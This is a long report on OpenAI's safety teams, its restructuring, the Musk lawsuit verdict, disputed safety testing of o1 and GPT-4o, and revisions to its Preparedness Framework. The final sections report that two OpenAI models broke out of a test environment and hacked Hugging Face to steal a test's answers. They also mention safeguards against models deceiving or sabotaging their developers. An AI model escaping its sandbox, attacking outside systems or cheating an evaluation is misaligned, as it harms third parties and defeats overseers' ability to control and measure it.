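OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist". He had left by July, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Mission Alignment was the third such team OpenAI had closed in 21 months, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

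In December 2025 OpenAI also advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job". The harms he mentioned included damage to users' mental health and cybersecurity, which are problems with products already in use.

Kolter, who chairs the board committee on safety and security, testified at the trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026). This is the best figure for the whole safety staff. He listed teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, investigations, and the rules for how models should behave. He said other teams had taken on some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

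In March, Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that AI companies' investment in safety staff looked tiny beside their spending on making models more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises the count as roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, well ahead of the other three companies. Mentat cautions that the count has no clear definition of safety work.

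In another reorganisation in July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen argued that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

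People also kept leaving over safety, including David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He criticized the pace of launches and the company's reliance on trial and error, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

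Kolter's figure of 200 cannot be compared with Kokotajlo's 16, because most of the teams Kolter listed do work that Kokotajlo did not count. OpenAI may well have more safety staff than it did in 2024 but fewer people working on the long-term dangers of AGI. Finding out would require repeating Kokotajlo's count with a published definition of who counts, which OpenAI does not appear to have done.

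## The September 2024 restructuring news and the dispute over o1

In September 2024 OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. Kahn and colleagues linked this fundraising to the company's planned restructuring and to the launch of its new model, o1. Altman wanted a simpler corporate structure partly because it would appeal to investors. He also wanted to show them that OpenAI still had the best technology, and one source said this was the main reason he was in a hurry to release o1. OpenAI later confirmed the link to the restructuring, but the link to o1 still depends on that one source.

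### The plan to end nonprofit control

Hays first reported the restructuring on September 13. According to two people familiar with the exchange, Altman admitted at one of his weekly all-staff meetings that OpenAI had outgrown its structure. He said it would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025, but did not describe what would replace it. Both sources were anonymous, but anyone at the meeting could have contradicted them, so the story was safer to publish than one about a private conversation.

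OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not say that it would stay in charge. The reply is compatible with everything Hays reported, though it sounds like a denial. A nonprofit can keep its own money and projects after losing the power to choose the company's directors. It can even own a large share of the company and still be outvoted by the other shareholders.

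OpenAI made the plan public on December 27. Hays (2024) reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the new company would probably be a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, and that a version of the nonprofit would remain but no longer have control. OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion and wanted more. It said that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" when the sums are this large. Hays also expected changes to the cap on investors' returns and to the rule that kept them from profiting from AGI.

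Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in May, posted that the nonprofit's governance and the profit cap were part of why she had joined in 2019. She called removing them "a step in the wrong direction". Some current employees told Fortune they were not unhappy about the plan. They hoped for less conflict now that colleagues they considered too academic, or too worried about safety to release anything, were leaving.

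OpenAI changed course in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control and that only the business beneath it would become a public benefit corporation. It completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, replacing the old capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft received about 27%.

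Hays had therefore reported Altman's plan correctly, and OpenAI carried out much of it. But the company dropped the part that most worried people like Krueger, which was ending nonprofit control. Fortune could hardly have known in September 2024 that this would happen, though someone who read only that year's stories would now have the wrong idea of who formally controls OpenAI. The foundation's control in practice is harder to judge, since it holds about a quarter of the shares and depends on its special right to appoint directors.

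### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its nonprofit purpose to enrich themselves. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that "the non-profit still controls the for-profit" and that the foundation had about $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Earlier that day, Musk's lawyer had argued that Altman and Brockman abandoned the mission when they removed the profit cap.

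On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury had not ruled on the merits of his complaint. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to the German broadcaster DW. The verdict protects OpenAI from Musk's claims, but it does not show that the restructuring was faithful to the company's founding purpose.

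### How OpenAI rated o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, the day before Hays's story. The model spends more time working through intermediate steps before it answers, and ChatGPT users see only a summary of those steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to refine this reasoning, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

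OpenAI assessed o1 under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating its models' dangerous capabilities and deciding whether it may release them. At the time, the policy allowed a release only if a model's risk, after safety measures, was "medium" or lower. In the system card, or safety report, for the preview and a smaller version called o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) rated both models medium overall. It rated them medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. The biological rating was based on tests in which the models helped experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI did not think the models would enable novices to create one, since that takes hands-on laboratory skill.

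The system card describes substantial testing. Starting in early August, outside experts probed versions of the models. The o1 models resisted the harder requests for harmful content much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o did. But some testers had little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, got an early version on August 26 and o1-preview itself on September 3, and had until September 9 to finish. It found that o1-preview did no better on autonomous tasks than the best model already available to the public, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

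OpenAI ran most of its own dangerous-capability tests on a "near-final" version. The finished one was somewhat better at hacking, solving 7.3% of professional-level challenges, up from 2.5%. OpenAI kept the low rating. It had already seen roughly the same performance in a version without the final safety training, so the increase should not have surprised anyone there. The increase still shows that late changes to a model can affect the results of safety tests.

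### Did staff object to the release?

Kahn and colleagues published their investigation on October 1, less than a week after Murati announced her resignation. Near the top, they wrote that "many OpenAI staff" thought o1 was not ready but Altman pushed to launch it anyway. The details further down come almost entirely from one person.

That source said the launch had caused friction among senior executives. Some staff thought the model performed too inconsistently and was not safe enough to release. Many of the teams under Murati were convinced that it was not ready and that nobody had really shaped it into a product, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them. According to the source, Altman had wanted to release o1 almost as soon as it finished training. When the article appeared, the post-training team was still making refinements that it would normally have finished before a launch.

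The reporters did interview other current and former employees, and they credited "sources" in the plural for the broader claim that OpenAI had rushed both o1 and GPT-4o. So the opening may be right. But a reader who stopped there would probably think several people had independently described a revolt over o1, and the article does not include such accounts. One person can truthfully report that many colleagues objected and still overestimate the number, especially if most of those colleagues worked nearby.

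Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, was the only named insider who wrote about a conflict over o1. He said that he and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, had once had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". They were arguing about chips during development, so his account does not help establish who opposed the launch.

OpenAI had been fairly open about the model's limitations. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, quoted the company's warning that this "early model" still lacked useful features such as web browsing. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the preview was partly meant to find out where the model needed improvement. Continued post-training is roughly what one would expect after a preview, so it is weaker evidence of recklessness than the October article suggests. The complaint about safety is more serious, but the source did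 not identify a dangerous capability that OpenAI had missed or a test it had skipped.

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5. In the system card for that version, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had again run its Preparedness tests on a near-final model, then used post-training to improve how well it followed instructions and formatting requests. The company decided that the earlier test results still applied. At least for the full o1, then, OpenAI publicly disclosed that it did some post-training after the main risk tests.

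OpenAI gave Fortune a statement about the o1 release from two directors on the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who formerly led the US National Security Agency. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. They did not say whether staff had objected or whether Altman had hurried them. An OpenAI spokesperson disagreed in general terms with many of the article's characterisations.

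Kolter had joined the board only about a month before the launch. At the 2026 trial he testified that it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", as KTVU reported. He was under oath and had good access to the company, but he was also one of its directors. His testimony was about the company as a whole, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the source's account of the argument over o1.

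### The rush to test GPT-4o

The October article has better evidence for its account of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May. A source told Fortune that the safety teams had only nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI chose May 13 to draw attention away from Google's developer conference, which was due to open on May 14.

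The Washington Post had already reported much of this in July, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into a single week and had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three anonymous people said that some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

The Wall Street Journal followed with its report on September 27, four days before Fortune's. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarises the Journal's account of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. The Journal had already published the nine-day figure and the later finding about persuasion. Fortune had its own sources for parts of this timeline, but the same people may have talked to both publications. Meyer's October 24 article in Fortune (2024) repeated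 the nine-day figure, crediting "sources" without mentioning the Journal.

The best confirmation came from OpenAI itself, and it matters more than whether the tests took seven or nine days. A representative of the company's preparedness team told the Post that the tests had taken one week, which was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed". "After that, we said, ‘Let’s not do it again,’" he added. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said the company would allow more time in future.

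The same representative described a precaution that Fortune left out. In April, seeing that time would be short, he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team held practice runs before the final model arrived and booked human evaluators in several cities. On this account, OpenAI was determined to launch on time, but not necessarily with the newest version.

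According to Fortune's source, the safety team had not finished or verified all its work by launch day, though its preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. A researcher later found that the model might pose a "high" persuasion risk, meaning it was unusually good at changing people's views or getting them to do things. OpenAI had rated that risk medium. If the correct rating was high, the company's own rules should have prevented the release.

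OpenAI said that the higher results came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect GPT-4o's actual risk. This is plausible, since persuasion is difficult to measure, but Fortune reported no details of the test or the flaw, so readers cannot tell who was right. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because someone whom a chatbot had talked into a conspiracy theory might never report it as a safety problem.

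### Later disputes over the Preparedness Framework

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion risk before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and monitor how people used the models. A result like the disputed one for GPT-4o could therefore no longer block a launch under the framework. OpenAI described the update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

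OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the first version had a "critical" level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Fortune did not name, defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than the risk of a chemical or biological attack.

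Under the new rules, OpenAI could also release "high risk" models if it had taken suitable steps to reduce the danger. Goldman and Kahn contrasted this with the old limit of "medium" risk. The difference is smaller than it looks because the old limit applied to risk after safety measures, so a model with dangerous abilities and good enough safeguards could already have qualified as medium. The new rules also gave OpenAI more room by allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

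Fortune returned to the framework in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as high risk for cybersecurity, although OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. This was also a legal question, because a California law, SB 53, now requires large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks.

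Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and expert judgement, the company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Fortune later changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

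In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) asked whether the models had reached the "critical" level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought they had on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach were severe enough.

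OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. Nolan described the framework as a voluntary commitment, but that was no longer accurate for California, as she had explained in her February article.

In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the breach and partly because a forthcoming model, Astra, might be critical. OpenAI also promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

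On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, and that it was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had therefore not rated either of the models in the breach critical, though *Path to Astra* does not explain why they fell short. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days before the rating, after setting stricter safety and security requirements.
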